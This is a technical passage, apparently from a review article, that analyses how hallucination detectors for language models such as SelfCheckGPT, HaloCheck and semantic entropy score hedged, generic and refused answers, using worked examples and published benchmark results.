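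Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This raised the correlation with the human labels from 74.14 to 78.84 for the NLI variant and from 78.32 to 85.90 for the prompt variant. But generic sentences would still pass, because a paragraph that gives Lyon as the birthplace entails "he was born in Europe".

Some later evaluations have a separate label for uninformative answers. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) marks a response as "uninformative" if it repeats a string, lacks relevant content, or says that the model doesn't know. This label would cover refusals but not an answer such as "somewhere in Europe", which is relevant, expresses no doubt, and doesn't repeat a string.

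### A version that keeps the neutral label

The name SelfCheckGPT now refers to more than one formula. *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* (Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the original formula to test answers to difficult science questions. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, instead uses the contradiction probability calculated from all three labels. It averages this probability over five samples for each sentence and gives the answer the highest sentence score.

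For any pair, the three-label probability of contradiction equals the original SelfCheckGPT score multiplied by the probability that the pair is not neutral. The two invented pairs were 99% neutral, so their scores fall from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.002 and 0.007. Neutral pairs no longer get arbitrary scores, but they now count as almost no risk.

The table shows the effect on a main answer that names Lyon when it is compared with all ten answers in set B or set D. The assumptions are that pairs naming the same city score 0, contradictions score 1, and the hedged pairs naming different cities have the logits of pair 1 or pair 2.

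| Method | Set B | Set D, pairs like pair 1 | Set D, pairs like pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NLI formula | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Contradiction probability from all three labels | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Prompt variant with a strict judge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the three-label formula, set D looks as reliable as ten repetitions of "Lyon". With the original formula, it looks somewhat less reliable, though the size of the difference has little to do with how much the cities vary. The choice of formula doesn't affect the result for set C, where every pair is entailment.

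We can't tell from the benchmark results which formula works better. On question answering, the NLI variant's average AUROC was between 62.6 and 73.7, depending on the model that wrote the answers, and the BERTScore variant's was between 60.3 and 72.9. The NLI variant had a large lead on WikiBio but almost none here. However, Li and colleagues also used a different classifier, fewer samples, other kinds of questions and another measure, so the change of formula may not have contributed to the smaller lead.

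The labels would not isolate vague answers either. GPT-4o-mini marked each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the benchmark leaves abstentions out of the scores. Only an explicit statement that the model doesn't know counts as an abstention. An answer that names a city with a hedge is therefore marked either correct or a hallucination, and a generic answer counts as correct if the grader decides it matches the reference.

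### Later detectors on coarse and hedged answers

Elaraby and colleagues proposed HaloCheck, an alternative that compares all pairs among five samples instead of comparing one main answer with the rest. It scores each pair from −1 for contradiction to 1 for agreement, with neutral at 0, and averages the scores. With ideal labels, sets A and C both get 1. Set B gets −0.38, because 31 of its 45 pairs are contradictions and 14 agree. In set D, those 31 pairs are neutral instead, so the score rises to 0.31.

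HaloCheck thus separates set D from set A, which the three-label version of SelfCheckGPT can't do, but it still rates set D as more consistent than set B. Elaraby and colleagues asked GPT-4 for help when the score of a smaller model's answers fell below a threshold, which they set at 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Set B would trigger a request at all four thresholds, and set D only at 0.4 and 0.6.

In one of their examples, a model was asked when the 1958 NBA Finals took place. It answered "April 1–13, 1958" four times and "in April" once, adding in that answer that the St. Louis Hawks won. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant scored the coarser answer 0.87, close to a full contradiction, although the exact dates entail "in April". HaloCheck scored the five answers together 0.73, which indicates good agreement.

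Elaraby and colleagues attribute the high SelfCheckGPT score to the added detail about the winner, which no other sample supports. That can't be the whole explanation if 0.87 is the average of the answer's two sentences. The sentence about the winner can score at most 1, so the one about April must have scored at least 0.74. A likely reason is that three of the four other samples contain only the dates. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues' method, SelfCheckGPT doesn't put the question before the answers, so nothing in the classifier's input showed that the dates referred to the Finals. A generic answer can therefore get a high score when the samples are fragments, even though generic claims are in principle easier to entail.

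On answers from several versions of the smaller model, HaloCheck's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of how much the samples agreed, compared with 0.73 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant. For ratings of factual accuracy, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.61. The ratings don't separate coarse or hedged answers from other answers.

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConFactCheck, which compares individual facts instead of sentences. It picks out the named entities in an answer, writes a question about each, has a language model answer it at low temperature, and uses another model to check whether the new answer matches the original. It would extract "Lyon" from "it may have been Lyon", which removes the hedge before the comparison.

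At low temperature, however, a model that produced set D would probably answer "Lyon" each time, so the check would find a match. A second step could still catch the problem by flagging the fact if the probabilities of the five most likely tokens are close to evenly spread. It is unclear whether the probabilities behind set D would be even enough.

Generic answers remain a weakness. "Europe" would probably lead to a question about the continent, which the model would answer consistently. "In a small town" contains no named entity to ask about. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant on four datasets, but they report no separate results for vague answers. No direct test of SelfCheckGPT on generic or hedged answers seems to have been published, so the scores calculated here for sets C and D remain predictions from the formulas.

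## Semantic entropy on single-sentence answers

Semantic entropy with strict clustering detects disagreements that the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT misses when answers are hedged. Strict clustering puts neutral pairs in separate clusters, just as it does contradictory pairs. The method tends to make the opposite mistake, flagging sound answers that differ only in detail or expressed confidence.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to improve on an older measure, the entropy of the exact wordings. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94, and it would be the same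 if the second answer were "Rome". Semantic entropy treats the first two answers as one meaning with probability 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

### From ten answers to one number

The program samples several answers to the question, usually ten, and sorts them one at a time into clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, in both directions and with the question placed before both answers. If the classifier returns entailment both times, the answer joins that cluster. If no cluster matches, the answer starts a new one.

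Comparing a new answer with one member of a cluster is enough in principle, because two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other. Classifier errors can break this rule, and the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no problem in practice.

The next step is to give each cluster a probability. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. "It may conceivably have been Turin" would therefore count for much less than "Turin". Farquhar and colleagues compensate by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, a correction that they say has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. They add up the resulting values within each cluster and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If P(C) is the probability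 of cluster C, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where the sum runs over all clusters. The 2023 version instead took a plain average of −ln P(C), so that a rare meaning counted as much as a common one.

For services that don't reveal token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version in which P(C) is the share of sampled answers in the cluster. This version needs only text, and it performed about as well as the full version in their tests.

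Published values are not always on the same scale. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, use base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times as large as it would be with natural logarithms. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of samples, to get a value between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms and ten samples, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30.

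### The four sets

The table applies the discrete version to the answers about the chemist's birthplace.

| Set | Assumption | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 10 | 0 |
| B | | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| C | All ten wordings entail each other | 10 | 0 |
| C | The classifier wrongly splits off one wording | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| D | Only the city matters | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| D | Two Lyon answers say "probably", all the others "possibly" | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1.37 |
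| D | Differences between hedges put every answer in its own cluster | Ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 |

Set D gets the same score as set B whether or not the classifier takes the hedges into account, as long as the hedges are equally strong. If every hedge means "possibly", a perfect classifier labels pairs of different cities neutral, while a cruder one that ignores the hedges labels them contradictions. Both labels give the same three clusters. With SelfCheckGPT, the classifier's handling of hedges made a large difference to the score.

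When the strength of the hedges varies, the entropy rises. "Probably Lyon" entails "possibly Lyon" but not the reverse, so strict clustering separates them. With correct labels, the entropy would reach 2.30 only if the five answers that name Lyon expressed five different degrees of confidence. A classifier that failed to recognise paraphrased hedges could produce the same value with fewer degrees. A neutral label therefore makes this method more likely to flag an answer, whereas it makes a detector that counts neutral as agreement less likely to do so.

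Flagging set D is justified, though its score may be too high. Flagging is harder to justify if a model answers "it was Lyon" five times and "it was probably Lyon" five times. These answers form two clusters of five and score 0.69, even though all ten name the same city.

Set C scores 0, the same as set A. The formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, so a cluster of ten empty answers gets the same score as a cluster of ten precise ones. But generic answers form a single cluster only if they are all equally coarse. Suppose the model says "in Europe" four times, "in France" three times and "in a small town" three times. No two of these entail each other in both directions, so they form three clusters with an entropy of 1.09. That is higher than the score of set B, even though all ten answers can be true together, unlike the cities in set B.

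Ten samples can also miss part of the variation. A meaning with 5% probability is absent from ten samples about 60% of the time, so set C could come from a model that would occasionally name a city. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the discrete entropy from ten samples was too low on average, compared with the full version calculated from 100 samples. They also note that clustering mistakes can raise the estimate by splitting answers that belong together.

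### How well the clusters match human judgement

The scores of 0 and 1.03 depend on the classifier recognising answers with the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues checked its judgements by hand and found it more than 92% accurate, but that accuracy depends on the answers being well formed. It fell to 61% on 100 comparisons of answers sampled at temperature 1.5, because many of those answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage.

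McCabe and colleagues compared complete automatic clusterings of answers with a human annotator's. They built a set of 131 questions with several acceptable answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had GPT-4o-mini answer every question 100 times. The annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each automatic method agreed with the annotator.

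| Method | Questions where the annotator found several meanings | Questions where the annotator found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier, without the question | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge of entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The last column is the most relevant to set C. When all answers to a question mean the same thing, the only possible mistake is to split them, and the two methods wrongly split 11% and 20% of the pairs. Among ten answers, separating one from the other nine splits 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. Mistakes at this rate would often raise set C's semantic entropy from 0 to around 0.33, making it look slightly less reliable than set A for a reason unrelated to its vagueness. But the questions call for answers of a few words, and the paper reports no separate figures for hedged or coarse answers.

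Differences in length cause some of these splits. Hoche and colleagues took pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and NLI classifiers gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. They trained a replacement that compares answers in the context of the question, but *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) still used strict clustering with DeBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, the kind of classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used.

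### Results on question answering

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. For the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so much of the signal comes from the clustering rather than the entropy formula.

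The larger test came in 2024. Farquhar and colleagues used six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. To judge entailment, the researchers chose GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

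| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model sees its sampled answers and rates the probability that its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression: a classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Farquhar and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included other kinds of mistakes that it isn't designed to find.

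Hedged and generic answers probably had little effect on this result. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves little room for qualifications, and the researchers seldom saw these models refuse to answer. They did not report results by how hedged or specific the answers were. The tests of MultiNLI classifiers on words such as "probably" do not show how GPT-3.5 would have labelled hedged pairs.

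### Sound answers that strict clustering splits

Farquhar and colleagues give one example in which the sampled answers differ in precision. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year, 1998, and others the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but isn't entailed by it, so the answers fell into two clusters and semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation. The entropy of the wordings classified the case correctly because the sentences were almost identical.

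Farquhar and colleagues call their clustering overly sensitive in this case. They add that the difference between a day and a year would matter in some contexts but probably doesn't here.

Changing the alarm threshold would not solve the problem. Two clusters have an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the threshold in this example must have been lower. A higher threshold would let the BSkyB answers pass, but it would also pass a set of five "Lyon" and five "Turin" answers, which also scores 0.69. Cluster sizes don't show whether the answers in different clusters are compatible. The relaxed clustering that Farquhar and colleagues use for biographies would put the two BSkyB answers in the same cluster.

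Li and colleagues found similar cases in NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model where hydrogen peroxide comes from in the body. Its low-temperature answer, the body's cells, matched the reference, "nearly all living cells". The nine samples included "neutrophils", "the phagocytes" and "certain cells". Neutrophils are a type of phagocyte, and phagocytes are cells, so these answers differ mainly in specificity. Other samples named enzymes or a chemical reaction, so differences in specificity explain only part of the high entropy. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results on NQ-Open to such fragmented clusters. The AUROC for the unmodified Llama model was 0.676 on this dataset, compared with 0.778 on TriviaQA.

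In the BSkyB example, a coarse answer raised the entropy because it appeared alongside more precise ones. If every sample had said "1998", the entropy would have been 0.

### When all the answers agree and are wrong

Farquhar and colleagues limit the method's scope to confabulations. They exclude consistent errors from the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where training has led a model to mislead its users. They also state that the method doesn't guarantee factuality. Kuhn and colleagues also say that it doesn't protect against deception.

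A true but generic answer isn't on this list, but it also falls outside the scope, because confabulations are both wrong and arbitrary and "somewhere in Europe" may be neither. The score of 0 for set C is correct as a measure of confabulation. It misleads only users who take a low score to mean that the model can name the town.

*Too Consistent to Detect* later studied the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues set aside. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0, as judged by mutual entailment. For four models and two datasets, the researchers built test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which none was. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the sets without self-consistent errors, but between 0.36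 and 0.54 on the others, which is no better than guessing and often worse. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little from sample to sample, which makes them look more suspect than errors that never vary.

These low values follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected the errors with the same kind of entailment test that the detector uses. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed stable or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

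Li and colleagues report a comparable figure from a pilot study in which the same Llama 3 model answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. In one of their examples, the model repeatedly gave "Orange" as the colour of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, although the team wore white.

Training may be one reason for such repetition. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster. These questions all get an entropy of 0, so the AUROC within this group is exactly 0.5. In a separate comparison, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B produced a single cluster for 28.5% of questions, while its base model did so for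 1.0%. The rate for an instruction-tuned Mistral model was also 1.0%, so the effect isn't universal. Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs rather than by entailment, and didn't count how many of the repeated answers were generic.

All this evidence applies to generic answers only by analogy. "Orange" is a specific answer that is wrong, whereas "somewhere in Europe" may be true but useless. *Too Consistent to Detect* excludes most generic answers. Its grading instructions treat "more than 50k" as not attempted when the reference is 120k, and the researchers removed all answers graded this way before testing the detectors. An entropy of 0 shows only that the samples agree, whether the answers are specific or generic.

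Generic answers also differ from self-consistent errors in how they can be remedied. Self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one, so a second model can often help expose them. But a second model would be unlikely to contradict the generic answer that the chemist was born in Europe.

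Li and colleagues tried to make models' errors more varied by fine-tuning them on many different wordings of the same correct answer. After this training, the answers about the color of the Broncos' uniforms included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white, while the previously correct answer "water" changed only in phrasing. At a threshold that accepted 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations missed on SQuAD fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. The gains were uneven, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes produced much of the improvement. On TriviaQA, for example, it raised a Qwen model's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and the best of the new variants reached 0.839.

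Nobody appears to have tried this training on generic answers. If a true generic answer behaved like "water", the model would word "somewhere in Europe" in new ways, and the entropy would stay at 0 as long as the classifier recognised the wordings as equivalent.

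## Semantic entropy on biographies, with a special rule for refusals

Semantic entropy compares answers to a single question, but a biography makes many claims at once. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions and measured the entropy of the answers. If they had instead had the model rewrite one sentence of the biography several times, one version might have described the person's family and another their profession, and the entropy would have been high even if the model knew both. They also changed how the method treats hedges, refusals and differences in detail.

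### The FactualBio experiment

The researchers picked 21 people at random from WikiBio, all with a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about each person and split the paragraphs into 150 factual claims. The researchers checked the claims by hand and found 45 of them wrong. They call the dataset FactualBio. Each claim then goes through four steps:

1. A language model sees the claim and the text before it, and writes three questions that the claim might answer. A second run of the same prompt brings the total to six.
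2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, seeing the text before the claim but not the claim itself.
3. For each question, the program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and calculates the discrete semantic entropy.
4. The average of the six entropies is the claim's score.

With four texts to cluster, the entropy for one question ranges from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39.

Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors, because some questions miss the point of the claim. Coarse questions would also lower the score. If the claim is "the chemist was born in Lyon", one of six questions might ask for the town and the other five for the country, the continent or something else the model knows. If the entropy is 1.04 for the town and 0 for the others, the average is 0.17.

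Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both baselines. One baseline asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the new answers, asked ten times whether the original one was true, and used the share of "yes" replies. The researchers also discarded the most suspect claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy gave higher accuracy until they had discarded 20% of the claims, at which point P(True) became slightly better.

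The ranking may depend on the model. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, adapted semantic entropy to reject unreliable sentences while a model is still writing. Papernotes' summary of that paper gives these AUROC values for FactualBio with Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Adapted semantic entropy | 0.729 |
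| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Original semantic entropy | 0.662 |
| Asking whether the claim is true | 0.576 |

Here P(True) beat the original method. But with 45 wrong claims and 105 right ones, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

According to Papernotes, one of the adaptations is to ask the model for all valid answers to a question, so that several correct answers don't raise the entropy. This could backfire when only one answer is correct. A model unsure of the chemist's birthplace might reply "Lyon or Turin" every time, which would give an entropy of 0.

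Using questions to check claims may also be unnecessary. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that checking whether whole sampled responses entail a claim worked as well as or better than more complex ways of scoring claims.

### Short answers instead of hedged ones

According to Farquhar and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to give "long, convoluted and highly hedged answers" unless told not to. They therefore prompt it to use as few words as possible, "e.g. only a name, place, or thing". If the model complies, "it was possibly Turin" becomes "Turin", and set D turns into set B, so the classifier doesn't have to interpret "possibly" when it compares the answers.

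However, the original claim keeps its wording, so a hedge in the biography still enters the comparison. The instruction doesn't prevent generic answers either, since "Europe" is as short as "Lyon". The article doesn't compare the short answers with the hedged ones they replaced, so it's unclear how much the instruction helped.

### Why refusals needed their own rule

GPT-4 often refused to answer the new questions. Refusals are a problem for semantic entropy because "not available" and "not provided" mean much the same thing in reply to the same question, so they should end up in one cluster. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) shows a similar pattern without an entailment classifier. It mapped GPT-3.5's replies to one request by meaning, and the refusals and full answers formed separate groups.

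Three refusals and the original claim would form clusters of three and one, with an entropy of 0.56, well below the maximum, even though none of the three new answers repeats the claim. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". If the rule considers only the three new answers, two refusals trigger it, while a single refusal counts as an ordinary answer.

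The table shows scores for the claim "the chemist was born in Lyon", assuming that the classifier labels every pair correctly, refusals share a cluster, and the maximum score is 1.39.

| The three new answers | Strict clustering, no refusal rule | Relaxed clustering and the refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon", three times | 0 | 0 |
| "Lyon", "Turin", "Ghent" | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| "Not available", three times | 0.56 | 1.39 |
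| "I don't know", three times | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| "Possibly Lyon", three times | 0.56 | 0 |
| "Europe", three times | 0.56 | 0 |

The rule misses "I don't know" because the reply contains none of the four strings. It would also miss "no record exists" and "that can't be determined". A hedged answer triggers the rule only if it contains one of those strings, so "Unclear, but probably Lyon" counts as a refusal even though it names a city, while "possibly Lyon" does not.

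Generic answers such as "somewhere in Europe" or "a small town" contain none of the strings. In the last row, none of the new answers confirms the town, yet the claim gets the same score as if all three had said "Lyon". Replies of "Europe" produce the lowest possible score and replies of "not available" produce the highest, although neither confirms the town. This difference comes partly from the refusal rule and partly from relaxed clustering, which merges "Europe" with the claim about Lyon.

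### How relaxed clustering can hide a contradiction

Farquhar and colleagues' classifier, DeBERTa, gave the best AUROC on their training data but missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To compensate, they introduced relaxed clustering, which lets two answers share a cluster if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

The relaxed rule also fixes some of the mistakes that strict clustering makes on sound answers, such as the BSkyB dates. It merges "possibly Lyon" with "probably Lyon" but still separates "possibly Lyon" from "possibly Turin". Set D therefore scores 1.03, the same as set B, even when its hedges differ in strength.

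But the relaxed relation is not transitive, meaning it can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. For example, "Lyon" matches "Europe" and "Europe" matches "Turin", but "Lyon" contradicts "Turin".

The clustering program depends on transitivity, because it compares each new answer with only the first member of each cluster. Suppose the program receives "Europe", "Lyon", "Turin" and "Lyon", in that order:

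1. "Europe" starts a cluster.
2. "Lyon" entails "Europe", and neither contradicts the other, so "Lyon" joins.
3. "Turin" also entails "Europe", so it joins too. The program never compares it with "Lyon".
4. The second "Lyon" joins for the same reason as the first.

All four answers are now in one cluster and the entropy is 0. If "Lyon" comes first instead, "Europe" and the other "Lyon" go into its cluster, but "Turin" contradicts it and goes into a separate one.

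| Rule | First answer | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Europe | Europe, Lyon, Turin, Lyon | 0 |
| Relaxed | Lyon | Lyon, Europe, Lyon / Turin | 0.56 |
| Relaxed | Turin | Turin, Europe / Lyon, Lyon | 0.69 |
| Strict | Any | Lyon, Lyon / Europe / Turin | 1.04 |

These values are calculated from the published rule, not measured. They assume that the biography experiment compared each answer with a cluster's first member, as usual, and that an answer joins the first cluster it matches. Nobody appears to have counted how often such merges happen in practice. Kuhn and colleagues attributed the dependence on order to classifier errors, but here it occurs even if every label is correct.

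One generic answer can put any number of contradictory answers in the same cluster. For example, if "somewhere in Europe" came before the ten answers of set B, all eleven would form a single cluster and the entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.

Putting the original claim first would prevent the worst cases. If the claim names Lyon, "Turin" can't join its cluster. If the claim is only that the chemist was born in Europe, "Lyon", "Turin" and "Ghent" all join, but they all support the claim, so a score of 0 is fair. Generic new answers would still count as full support for a specific claim, as when all three answers are "Europe".

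Other clustering methods handle non-transitive relations differently. *DraMaze* (2026), a paper on generating drama scripts, merges two clusters only if every member of one matches every member of the other. Combined with the relaxed rule, this would always keep "Lyon" and "Turin" apart, but the entropy would still be 0.56 or 0.69 depending on the order. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which measures how diverse a model's outputs are, puts two answers in the same cluster if a chain of matches connects them. The order would then make no difference, but "Europe" would connect "Lyon" to "Turin", so the entropy would always be 0.

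Several later implementations use strict clustering, including those of McCabe and colleagues and *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning affects hallucination detection. *Propaganda AI* (2025) also uses it. Its program checks only whether the judge's reply contains the word "entailment", so it would need changes to apply the relaxed rule, which treats neutral and contradiction differently.

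Strict clustering can still merge answers wrongly if the classifier makes mistakes. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment classifier on trivia questions and Google searches, and 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. In a blog post about their method, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The brain is part of the central nervous system, so this merged a specific answer with a coarser one.

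### Later filters for refusals

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) uses high entropy to choose the questions a model should learn to decline. If the training works, the model will decline those questions in nearly every sample, and without a rule for refusals, their entropy would then be near 0.

No later paper on semantic entropy appears to have measured the effect of a refusal filter. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues remove empty samples before clustering, which would not remove a written refusal. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* uses a language model to label the graded answers, with a separate label for refusals, but refusals were rare in its tests. The original article doesn't show the effect of its refusal rule either, because it gives no results without the rule.

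*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on measuring bias, gives some idea of how well string filters work on other tasks. It checked 67 replies that its filter had flagged and found that 63 were refusals. The filter was right about all 54 replies that began with a refusal phrase. The four mistakes were long, substantive answers with such a phrase in the middle, and excluding them changed the paper's reported ratio for these replies from 2.25 to 2.15. The audit covered only flagged replies, so it doesn't show how many refusals the filter missed. For answers of a few words, such as those about the biographies, missed refusals are probably a bigger problem than wrongly flagged answers.

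*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) had more trouble with false alarms, because models often objected to a request and then answered it anyway. It therefore searched each reply for a yes or no answer before searching for refusal phrases. A similar check that looked for a place name first could keep "unclear, but probably Lyon" from being counted as a refusal.

Filtering can also change the mix of questions in a test. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) searched replies for phrases such as "as an AI" and "I don't have", and kept 11,515 of 15,000 questions. Most of the discarded questions concerned personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations. A detector test that used the remaining questions would include few that models tend to decline.

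*ConfidenceBench* (2026) keeps refusals and gives each one a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. Farquhar and colleagues similarly assign refusals maximum uncertainty. Both rules treat a refusal as a sign of ignorance, which is a drawback when a model refuses for another reason. Most refusals in *ConfidenceBench* came from questions that required looking up a word in a text, and most of those were because the models declined to reproduce copyrighted works.

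## Confidence measured as the absence of contradiction

Contradiction-rate confidence, which treats neutral pairs as agreement, scores a single answer against the samples. For an assertion A and k sampled answers, Yona and colleagues define it as

conf(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / k

They draw 20 samples and have Gemini Ultra, a language model from Google, decide which of them contradict A.

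Yona and colleagues chose this measure because they consider mutual entailment too strict for models that often "over-elaborate". Clustering by mutual entailment splits answers that differ only in detail, such as the BSkyB dates. In their example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born sometimes answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" and sometimes "Hawaii", and their formula gives both answers a confidence of 1.

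Samples can raise an answer's confidence without supporting it. If one of ten samples is "Lyon" and the other nine are "somewhere in Europe", "Lyon" still gets a confidence of 1. The formula also doesn't account for how the contradicting answers are distributed. If five of ten samples are "Lyon", its confidence is 0.5 whether the other five are all "Turin" or five different cities. Semantic entropy would be 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second.

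The table shows scores for answers from the four sets, each scored against all ten answers in the same set. The scores are based on the assumptions that every hedge in set D means "possibly" and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Set | Answer scored | Confidence, hedges kept | Confidence, hedges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| B | Lyon | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Turin | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | Somewhere in Europe | 1 | 1 |
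| D | Possibly Lyon | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | Possibly Turin | 1 | 0.3 |

With the hedges kept, every answer in set D looks as reliable as "Lyon" in set A.

### Removing the hedge before the comparison

Yona and colleagues avoid this problem by separating what each answer asserts from how firmly it asserts it. With one prompt, the judge extracts the bare assertion and rates its decisiveness. In an example from that prompt, "I think" before the number of a TV episode gives a decisiveness of 0.8. With a second prompt, the judge checks whether two bare assertions contradict each other. In that prompt's examples, "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't contradict each other, but "right winger" and "striker" do.

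The extraction also handles answers that name alternatives. The prompt's example lists two assertions for "either the first or second episode" and gives a decisiveness of 0.5. "Lyon or Turin" would likewise become two uncertain claims instead of one stable answer. However, Liu and Cohan (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that the procedure assumes the same number and order of assertions in every sample.

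Eikema and colleagues compare each assertion with the full text of a sample, so the samples still contain their hedges. Their prompt therefore has the judge rewrite both answers without hedges before giving a verdict. The judge must not turn a hedge into a negation, so "it's highly improbable that A" becomes "A" rather than "not A". "Unlikely to have been Lyon" and "unlikely to have been Turin" are logically neutral, but they count as a contradiction once the hedges are removed. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 pairs. The paper doesn't report whether the judge's mistakes involved hedges or differences in detail.

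Removing the hedges gives set D the same scores as set B, however strong or weak the hedges are. It also means that "probably Lyon" and "possibly Lyon" count as agreeing, whereas strict clustering separates them. But the score then leaves out the uncertainty that the hedges expressed. If all ten answers were "it is very unlikely to have been Ghent", the confidence in "Ghent" would be 1, so a user would also need to see the decisiveness.

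Set C keeps its perfect score because it has no hedges to remove. The correction can't help with generic answers, since their problem is what they assert.

No published comparison seems to show how much this step improves error detection. Yona et al. and Eikema et al. instead use the confidence to check whether a model's wording matches the variation in its answers.

### Faithfulness and the cMFG score

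Yona and colleagues call a response faithful if its decisiveness matches the model's confidence. For a response with n assertions, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

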